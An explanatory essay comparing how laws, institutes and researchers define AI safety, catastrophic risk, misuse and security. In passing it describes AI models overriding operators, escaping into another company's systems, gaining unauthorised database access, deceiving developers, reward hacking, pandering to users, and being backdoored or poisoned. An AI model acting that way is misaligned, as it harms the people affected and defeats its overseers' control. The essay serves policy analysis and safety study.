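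A demanding test can be defended, because an order to withdraw a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses, and officials could misuse the power against a company they disliked. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. These risks support judicial review, which the FRONTIER Act also provides, but they do not show that the government should have to wait for a court while a catastrophe is imminent. After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

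### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act defines *systemic risk* as risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no casualty figure, but the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model and use it.

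The four risks that signatories to the code of practice have to assess make this more definite:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks* include making weapons easier for malicious actors to obtain, or more destructive.
- *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence* covers help with large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
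- *Harmful manipulation* covers the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The American definitions have counterparts to the first three but not to manipulation. A model could help a party steal an election through personalised lies without causing any injury or loss of property, so the state laws would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, but the code requires developers to consider it.

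The European approach covers more kinds of harm but gives developers less certainty than California's, which specifies a number of casualties. The European term "significant impact" has no numerical threshold, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a risk to 500 people qualifies.

### Thresholds that developers chose

Some developers have set thresholds far above those in the state laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, referred to severe harm without giving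 a figure.

An accident that killed 200 people would be below OpenAI's 2025 threshold and well above California's. A company can keep a higher threshold for its own purposes, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk as the state defines it. The law lets each developer decide which capabilities would create such a risk and how to test for them.

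### Forty injuries, ten times

When a failure recurs, whether it qualifies as catastrophic can depend on how a definition counts harm. Suppose a frontier model controls the ventilation at ten factories. Over a year, it overrides the operators once at each factory, and each time fumes seriously injure 40 workers, for a total of 400. Nobody dies, and property damage is small.

| Definition | Met? | Reason |
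|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in the three state laws | No | Each incident injures 40 people, not more than 50 |
| Critical safety incident in the three state laws | Yes, ten times | Loss of control caused bodily injury |
| Critical safety incident in the FRONTIER Act | Yes, ten times | Loss of control is enough |
| EU systemic risk | Arguably | There is no minimum number, and the failure spread across users, but it must stem from the model's high-impact capabilities |
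| EU serious incident | Yes, ten times | Each event seriously harmed people's health |
| OECD serious AI incident | Yes, ten times | Each event seriously harmed people's health |
| Severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 framework | No | Even the total is below "thousands" |

A single event with 51 serious injuries would have met the size requirement in the state laws, although it would have harmed about an eighth as many people. Anthropic's draft would give the same result if its thresholds apply to each incident separately. Stanciuc reports that the draft's thresholds mirror California's, so officials might have had no power to block the model even after the ninth factory.

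Small changes to the example would change the answer. If a faulty update had caused all ten failures on the same morning, a court might treat them as a single incident with 400 casualties. The state laws do not define "incident", so a developer could argue that there were ten. If the model had misread its sensors instead of overriding the operators, no loss of control would have occurred. The ten events would then be neither catastrophic nor reportable under the state laws, although they would still count as serious incidents for the OECD and the EU.

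The state definitions also cover risk, so earlier failures can be evidence that a larger one is foreseeable, even though their victims don't count toward a combined total. Suppose the developer plans to install the same model at a factory where 200 people work near the fumes. After several failures elsewhere, it would be hard to deny a material risk of injuring more than 50 people at once.

### The case for a high threshold

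Supporters of the American approach want developers to know what the law requires. Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would give them "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A casualty figure is more helpful after an accident, when investigators can count victims, than before one, when a developer has to judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material. The choice of figure is also partly arbitrary. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, used 100 casualties instead of more than 50, and no calculation shows that either number is right.

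A second aim is to limit how many companies bear the cost. California's legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Representative Scott Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act as focusing on a handful of companies. But the casualty threshold does little to serve this aim, because a company's duties under the state laws depend on how much computing power it used for training and how much revenue it has. If California lowered the threshold from more than 50 casualties to more than five, the law would cover the same companies, but they would have more risks to assess.

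The same legislature also accepted that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation, so it treats the present limit on who is covered as provisional.

A better reason for a high threshold is that some losses are irreversible. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, argues for safeguards before a preventable catastrophe occurs. Courts can order a company to compensate 40 injured workers, and engineers can correct the fault before it injures anyone else. Neither remedy works well for an engineered epidemic, because the company may not have enough money to compensate the victims and improving the next model would not undo the deaths.

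This justifies special attention to catastrophes, but not ignoring smaller harms. A regulator could require thorough assessments for catastrophic risks and short reports for lesser ones, as the separate category of critical safety incidents already does to some extent.

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 listed the trade group TechNet as opposing the bill unless lawmakers amended it, even though the bill already used a narrow definition with the figure of more than 50 people. According to the analysis, some groups might not have had time to update their positions after recent changes.

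### Deaths below the threshold and slow harm

Some critics object to having a number at all. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. This would be an unfair description of the state laws. A company that negligently kills 50 people in California has not acted lawfully merely because SB 53 defines catastrophe as more than 50, and New York's act preserves all duties under other laws. The complaint is stronger against Anthropic's draft, where the figure limits the government's power to intervene. If officials foresaw 45 deaths but could not use that power because of the threshold, the model could in practice stay in use.

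A more damaging objection is that many harms do not occur in one large incident. Suppose a popular chatbot contributes to one suicide a week. That is 52 deaths a year, more than the state threshold, but each is a separate event. Gradual damage to trust, employment or democratic institutions may involve no identifiable incident.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes this argument further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She argues that AI could contribute to a collapse through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. If she is right, a definition that ignores everything below 50 casualties may miss some of the causes of the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. But a regulator can rarely tell in advance which small disruptions will combine in this way, so her argument is little help in deciding what to report.

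Defenders can reply that other laws deal with smaller harms. Product liability, employment law and consumer protection apply to injuries of any size, and both federal proposals would leave state child-safety laws in place. The reply works only if those laws exist and are enforced. The factory workers could probably sue, but someone whose job or local newspaper slowly disappears may have nobody to sue.

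Federal law could also limit what the states do next. Hashim reports that both proposals would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, which federal law would cover instead. If so, a narrow federal definition would help people who worry about slow harm, because it would leave the states more room to legislate on everything else.

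A law could instead add up casualties with a common cause over a year. The factory model would then exceed a limit of 50 at the second accident. But such a count would penalise widely used systems. A model that seriously harms one user in a million would reach 100 casualties if it had 100 million users, while a model a hundred times as dangerous would reach only ten with 100,000 users. The law would therefore also need to measure the rate of harm.

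### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, so there is more evidence about the risks than about how well the law works. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that once-hypothetical risks became serious, documented concerns in the year after the law passed. Models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

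The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

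If reporting is meant to gather evidence, a high threshold is a drawback because it can exclude revealing incidents in which nobody is hurt. For example, Bastians and Herbosch judged that the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems was reportable under the EU Act. Nobody was injured, so it would not count as a loss-of-control incident under SB 53. OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if it met another part of the definition, for instance because the models had deceived the company in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would count the loss of control even without an injury.

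*Trust but Verify* recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for stronger arrangements for evaluating models and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The law does not provide for regular review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets how many people would have to be harmed.

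## Accident, misuse and attack: which causes count as safety

Two definitions of AI safety can list the same harms but differ on whether an event counts as a safety issue, because one includes every cause of those harms and the other only some. The British government's definition, for example, includes both accidental and deliberate harm, while many engineers would treat deliberate harm as a security issue.

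The hospital's dosing program can illustrate four kinds of cause. Suppose that a patient dies in each case.

- *Malfunction.* An update changes the units, and the program recommends a dose ten times too high.
- *Foreseeable misuse.* The program works as designed, but a nurse uses it for a child although the supplier intended it only for adults. The nurse means no harm, and the supplier could have predicted the mistake.
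- *Malicious use or attack.* A relative asks the program what dose would kill the patient, which makes the program a tool of the crime. Or a hacker alters its recommendations, which makes the program the target.
- *Many systems or actors, with no single fault.* Every hospital in a region uses the program, and one morning it correctly recommends the same substitute drug to all of them. Stocks run out by noon, and a patient who can take nothing else dies.

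The harm is the same in each case, but different people could have prevented it. Testing might have caught the wrong units, and a check on the patient's age might have stopped the nurse. Access controls would have hindered the hacker. In the last case, neither the supplier nor any hospital has a defect to correct, so someone would have to monitor drug stocks across the region.

### Checksums and secret keys

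Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against adversaries. Not every safety standard follows this convention. Guide 51's definition of safety, for example, does not mention intention. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue that AI researchers should adopt the convention, and explain it with an example from computer networks.

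A system can be very reliable against accidents and still be easy to attack. Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 417 with a simple checksum, the sum of its digits, which is 12. If interference on the line turns the 1 into a 9, Bob receives 497, adds the digits, gets 20 and notices the error. But if an adversary, Eve, changes the number to 497 and the checksum to 20, Bob notices nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, so that Eve cannot work out the right code for the altered number.

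Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps its data confidential, resists tampering and stays available when people need it.

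Under these definitions, the wrong units and the nurse's mistake are safety problems, and the hacker is a security problem. Lin and colleagues divide misuse in the same way. They call it a safety failure when a user relies on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, and a security failure when an attacker uses prompt injection (feeding a model instructions that override its safeguards).

The formal definitions leave a gap, however. Suppose a criminal downloads a voice-cloning model that has no safeguards and uses it to impersonate someone's daughter on the phone. Under these definitions, this is not a safety failure, because the criminal intends the harm. It is not a security failure either, because nobody has attacked the model, which works as designed. Lin and colleagues elsewhere include deliberate misuse under security, which closes the gap but goes beyond their own definition.

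A model that evades its developer's controls is also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem because nobody intended the result. But the defences must work against a system that may search for ways around them, so engineers need methods more like Alice's secret key than her checksum.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, is a harder test of the distinction. Suppose the dosing program learns from 100,000 past prescriptions, and an attacker changes 100 of them to show ten times the correct dose of a rare drug. A year later, with the attacker long gone, the program recommends an overdose.

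Lin and colleagues classify poisoning as a security problem. But if a clerk had mistyped the same 100 records in the same way, the same training process would have produced the same program. An investigator couldn't determine by testing the program whether the errors were deliberate, and would have to find out how they got into the records.

The definition of safety does not specify whose intention matters, and the attacker intended the overdose while the hospital and the supplier did not. The definition also requires a system to avoid harm despite uncertainty about its training data. Read literally, this includes uncertainty about whether someone has tampered with the data.

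Lin and colleagues partly answer this by accepting that one kind of failure can cause the other. In their example, an attacker takes control of an autonomous vehicle, which is a security breach, and makes it crash, which is a safety failure. Likewise, the poisoning is a security breach and the overdose is a safety failure, so an incident database would need to record both.

Distinguishing accidents from attacks is still useful for prevention. Suppose the supplier checks a random 1 per cent of the records against the original prescriptions. If a clerk has mistyped 100 records, the supplier has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If ten well-chosen records are enough to corrupt the program, an attacker who knows about the check will change only ten, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The attacker may also forge the original prescriptions. Random checks are a reasonable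 defence against typing errors, but against an attacker the supplier also needs to restrict who can edit the records and log every change.

Assigning safety and security to separate teams has a drawback, because a measure that helps one can hurt the other. Lin and colleagues point out that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Making a model's reasoning more transparent helps engineers find faults but can also show attackers where the model is weak.

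### Two official meanings of "misuse"

The EU AI Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The first part resembles Guide 51. The second, on the European Commission's page, explicitly includes other AI systems. For example, a ward's monitoring system might report patients' weights in pounds while the dosing program reads them as kilograms. Each system would meet its own specification, but patients would receive more than twice the right dose.

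This extends the law to some harms that no single fault caused. But the duty still falls on the provider of one system, who can foresee a mismatch of units more easily than a regional drug shortage.

Misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose. Under the Act, providers set that purpose through their advertising and sales statements as well as their instructions. A supplier whose brochure shows the dosing program on a children's ward would struggle to describe the nurse's use as misuse.

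The definition does not limit misuse to innocent mistakes. Read literally, it includes some crimes, because criminals' use of voice cloning is at least as predictable as a nurse's shortcut. Article 15 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against attacks, including data poisoning. The law thus keeps the engineers' distinction but makes the same company responsible for both categories.

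By contrast, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "misuse" for deliberate harm. More than 100 experts contributed to their review of the evidence, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- *Malicious use* includes fraud and other crimes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
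- *Malfunctions* include unreliable output and loss of control.
- *Systemic risks* include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Bengio and colleagues warn that these groups do not cover every case and can overlap. The nurse's mistake does not fit well in any of them, because the nurse meant no harm, the program did not malfunction, and one wrong dose is not an effect on society. Manipulation overlaps two groups. Bengio and colleagues list it under malicious use, but some of the harms they discuss there may be unintentional, such as people becoming dependent on AI.

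Bengio and colleagues note that the EU uses "systemic risk" differently from their report. In the report, a systemic risk results from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In the AI Act, it is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. If one person used such a model to start an epidemic, the EU would call the risk systemic, while Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use. If thousands of firms each bought a capable chatbot and stopped hiring junior staff, Bengio and colleagues would call the risk systemic, but the EU would do so only if the effect came from capabilities specific to the most advanced models.

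Lin and colleagues cite the report's 2025 edition as an example of "AI safety" used too broadly, because it included preventing malicious use. They worry that a single label makes it harder to match methods to threats. The 2026 edition still includes malicious use as a cause of harm, but it covers a narrower range of harms, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It is meant to complement other assessments of those broader concerns, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

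### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so anyone translating a Chinese policy on AI *anquan* into English has to choose between them. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, chose "safety" for the English title of its main framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" for the next version. TC260's own English text uses both words, sometimes together, as in a heading on "safety and security risks".

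The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 released on 9 September 2024, classifies risks by where they arise. "Inherent" risks come from models, data and computing systems. "Application" risks affect cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. The classification does not depend on intent, so accidents and attacks appear together. Hallucinations, in which a model presents false content as fact, are in the same list as adversarial attacks, and a single entry on training data includes both false or biased content and deliberate poisoning.

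*Anquan* also appears in the Chinese term for national security, and the framework covers national security too. TC260 lists the risk that other countries will use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It also lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", such as spreading fake news to interfere in another country's affairs. A chip embargo would not be a safety problem under most Western definitions of AI safety.

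The language makes this breadth natural but does not fully explain it. The authors also work on cybersecurity standards, and the government has political reasons to control information. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Chinese Communist Party's focus on information content as "unwavering". A broad definition makes it less likely that a harm will be no department's responsibility. But the same word can then justify both a check on drug doses and a restriction on political speech, so readers have to look at the particular rule to know which is meant.

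The committee released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version keeps the earlier structure, refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer find growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

China Daily (2025) reports that version 2.0 also adds a category of "derivative" risks, which are risks to society from AI applications. Version 1.0 had already mentioned upheaval in employment, but under ethics. The newspaper also describes a warning about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain that knowledge. Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could help non-experts make such weapons, and it listed AI seizing control from humans as a separate risk.

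The table compares which causes each text covers.

| Text | Malfunction | Foreseeable misuse | Malicious use or attack | No single fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' definition of safety | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear, since it describes a single system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Attacks on the system, yes; crimes committed with it, unclear | Partly, through foreseeable interactions |
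| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes | No group of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese framework, version 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain replaced it with "security", which engineers conventionally use for protection against adversaries rather than accidents, but the British institute did not give up its work on accidents.

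*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, said, "Both AI safety and security are in scope". The institute planned evaluations in four areas: capabilities that could help malicious actors, impacts on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI could help people develop weapons, attack computer systems, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement,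 Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which had made bias an evaluation priority. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the institute's staff are scientists, not politicians, and do not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including one that supports technical and social solutions to discrimination.

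But Kyle included more than human adversaries in the institute's scope. He told the Munich conference that risks might also come from "the models themselves" and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

The institute's later work matches that description. The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas. Alignment research concerns how reliably AI systems behave as intended, which is a safety question even by the engineers' convention. Bias is not on the list, but the list gives only examples, so the institute may still study it. The institute has also continued its work on persuasion, which the 2023 plan had put under impacts on society, and that work led to a paper in the journal *Science*.

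The institute's December 2025 trends report focused on capabilities relevant to security. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* highlights its finding that a model first completed a cyber task requiring up to ten years of experience in 2025. The report also suggested that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

The institute therefore mainly dropped a kind of harm rather than a kind of cause. "Security" in its name refers to protecting the country from the most serious dangers, whether from criminals or from a model nobody can control.

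Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* includes his warning that this could leave unaddressed a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute. The Independent reported that Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, had promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

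The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of frontier AI. Such models have cyber vulnerabilities, so using them for defence could weaken security.

Kyle's defence is partly convincing, because an institute that concentrates on fewer risks may study them better, and another body can work on bias. But the institute has £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. Kyle did not promise the programmes on bias comparable funding or access in his letter, and without such access they may not discover that a model discriminates until the public is already using it.

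The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its name still refers to security, but ministers continue to use the older term, "safety". Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority".

### The American institute's new tasks

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for malign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden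 ways to control a system or trigger harmful behaviour. Like data poisoning, planting a backdoor is deliberate, but the result can look like a malfunction.

The word "demonstrable" limits the work to risks supported by strong evidence. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps with a known cyberattack, but demonstrating that a future model will escape control is much harder. The statement does not mention loss of control, bias or effects on jobs, although "such as" allows for other risks. An early CAISI publication followed the new priorities closely. Released in September 2025, it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for security weaknesses and repetition of Chinese government narratives, as well as performance.

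Carvao (2025) interprets the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the institute's core mission continuing under another name, with support from both parties. Each is partly right, because the government kept a body within NIST that tests advanced models but also gave it commercial aims.

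One of those aims is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This has little to do with preventing harm from AI, whatever its cause. The Chinese framework's entry on export restrictions similarly treats other countries' trade policy as a risk to AI safety.

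## What technical AI safety research means by safe

Researchers who build and test AI systems need a definition of "safe" that they can check by experiment. "Does not harm people" is hard to test in a laboratory, where the system may be unfinished and no member of the public is at risk. They have therefore mostly defined safety by how a system behaves, above all whether it does what its designers intended.

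### From accidents to severe harm

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's early agenda, wrote about accidents. They defined these as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of machine learning systems. Both conditions matter. A robot that behaves oddly without hurting anything has not had an accident in this sense, and neither has one that does damage on purpose for its designer. They described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

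- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people cannot check every item.
- *Safe exploration.* While trying out mopping strategies, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
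- *Distributional shift.* The robot learned to clean an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated it as separate from the problem of accidents.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a similar definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET described AI safety as machine learning research that looks for the causes of "unintended behavior" and develops tools to make systems work "safely and reliably". This definition drops the condition that the behaviour be harmful, and it uses "safely" to explain safety.

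*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the field, defining its aim as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from situations that are individually rare but very varied. A driverless car, for example, may meet a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The paper also includes resistance to attackers, the detection of malicious use and the use of machine learning to defend against cyberattacks, so its definition covers deliberate harm as well as accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws the same contrast, describing the 2016 agenda as focused more directly on alignment and robustness.

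*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases to find aspects that technical frameworks did not adequately address. The 2016 list classifies an accident by where the technical design went wrong. In the Tempe crash, that classification would cover the system's misjudgment of the pedestrian more easily than the operator's inattention.

Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) brought intent back to the centre and raised the severity of harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks into four areas:

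- *Misuse* means that a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment* means that the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent. For example, it gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong.
- *Mistakes* are harms the system did not know it would cause. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
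- *Structural risks* arise among many people, organisations or systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues address only misuse and misalignment, and only cases that would "significantly harm humanity". They argue that ordinary safety engineering already works well against mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. They set the threshold this high because nobody can wait to observe such harms before deciding how to prevent them. An overdose caused by the hospital's dosing program is outside their scope both because it is a mistake and because it harms only one patient.

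Defining risk areas by the developer's intent also leaves out harms that the developer intends. If a developer wants a gambling app that keeps addicts betting, and the app does so, neither the users nor the system have acted against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues accept that their list of risk areas is not exhaustive.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explained "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure" and described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that many definitions of alignment refer to an AI system's goals and values, but scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Much research therefore focuses on behaviour and uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

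### Turning "safe" into a requirement

Researchers have to write down how they intend a system to behave before they can test whether it does. Bengio and colleagues borrow three terms from engineering. A *specification* states exactly how the system should behave. *Verification* checks whether the system meets the specification, and *validation* checks whether meeting it gives users and society what they need.

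Suppose the specification for the dosing program is "never suggest more than twice the dose in the reference table". A tester can verify this by running the program on thousands of patient records. But if the table is wrong for newborns, the program can pass every test and still suggest doses that poison them. Only validation by someone who knows about newborns would reveal the problem.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the same problem in symbols. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, Π is the set of all policies a system could follow, and Π_H is the subset people would accept. Designers usually cannot list every policy in Π_H, so they train the system to score well on a measurable criterion. The best-scoring policy may be outside Π_H. If the hospital rewards its program for short stays, for example, the program may learn to suggest doses that mask symptoms until the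 patient has gone home.

Bengio and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. The training achieves the approval that the designers measured, but users also need the chatbot to disagree with them when they are wrong.

Three formal definitions of safety handle this problem differently, but all of them require someone to define harm outside the mathematics.

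### Safety as less risk and less uncertainty

Most machine learning systems learn by making their average error small. Let X be the information about a case, such as a patient's age and weight, and let Y be the right answer. The system learns a rule h, so its answer is h(X). The *loss* L measures how far that answer is from the right one. The *risk* of the rule is its expected loss,

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)],

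where E means the average over all the cases the system could meet. Nobody has data on all of them, so training minimises the average over m known examples instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the information for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and Σ adds up the losses from all m examples.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) argues that low average harm is not enough for safety. It defines safety as minimising both the risk and the *epistemic uncertainty* of harms, meaning uncertainty due to knowledge that people lack but could in principle obtain. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) gave the same definition earlier that year, drawing on a general one from engineering. Under this definition, an unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity is above some threshold.

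An invented example shows what average-loss training can miss. Two versions of the dosing program make errors at these rates:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors for adults | 1% | 1.1% |
| Errors for newborns | 50% | 10% |
| Average if 1 patient in 1,000 is a newborn | 1.05% | 1.11% |
| Average if half the patients are newborns | 25.5% | 5.55% |

Training on the records of a general hospital, where 1 in 1,000 patients is a newborn, favours version A. If a maternity hospital then buys the program, about a quarter of its suggestions there will be wrong.

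Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest several remedies, one of which resembles an engineer's safety margin. Let θ stand for whatever the designers do not know, in this case the share of newborns. The designers choose the rule h that minimises

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)],

where R(h, θ) is the rule's risk for a given θ, and R\*(θ) is the lowest risk they could have achieved if they had known θ. Suppose A and B are the only options, and the share of newborns could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to a half. At worst, A is about 20 percentage points worse than the better choice, while B is only 0.06 points worse. The designers should pick B. This protects patients only against the uncertainty that somebody thought to include in θ.

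Another remedy is to let the system decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Many systems decline when a case is close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary is a poor guide for unusual cases, because the system had few or no such examples to learn the boundary from. They recommend sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person.

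They also treat one kind of fairness as a safety margin, by limiting a protected group's risk of harm to, for example, 1.25 times the risk for everyone else. NIST, by contrast, treats fairness and safety as separate.

In this approach, society and the people who know the application must define harm. A standard loss function can't, because it measures only distance from the right answer. It may give the same score to a dose 5 milligrams too high and one 5 milligrams too low, even if only the first would kill. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public's tolerance of harm also varies, since people accept hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. They exclude most faults in advertising and media recommendation because these cause no immediate, severe harm to people. That would leave out many slow harms, such as a loss of trust in news.

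### Safety as a limit on expected cost

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Safe* reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts it, reward measures task performance and cost measures safety. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to find the policy π that maximises

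E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.

The symbol τ stands for one complete run of the system, with all its states and actions. R(τ) is the total reward from that run and C(τ) is the total cost. E is the average over the runs that policy π produces, and κ is the highest average cost allowed.

A separate limit rules out any policy whose average cost exceeds κ, however large its reward. If a designer instead subtracted the cost from the reward and maximised the difference, a large enough reward could justify any amount of harm.

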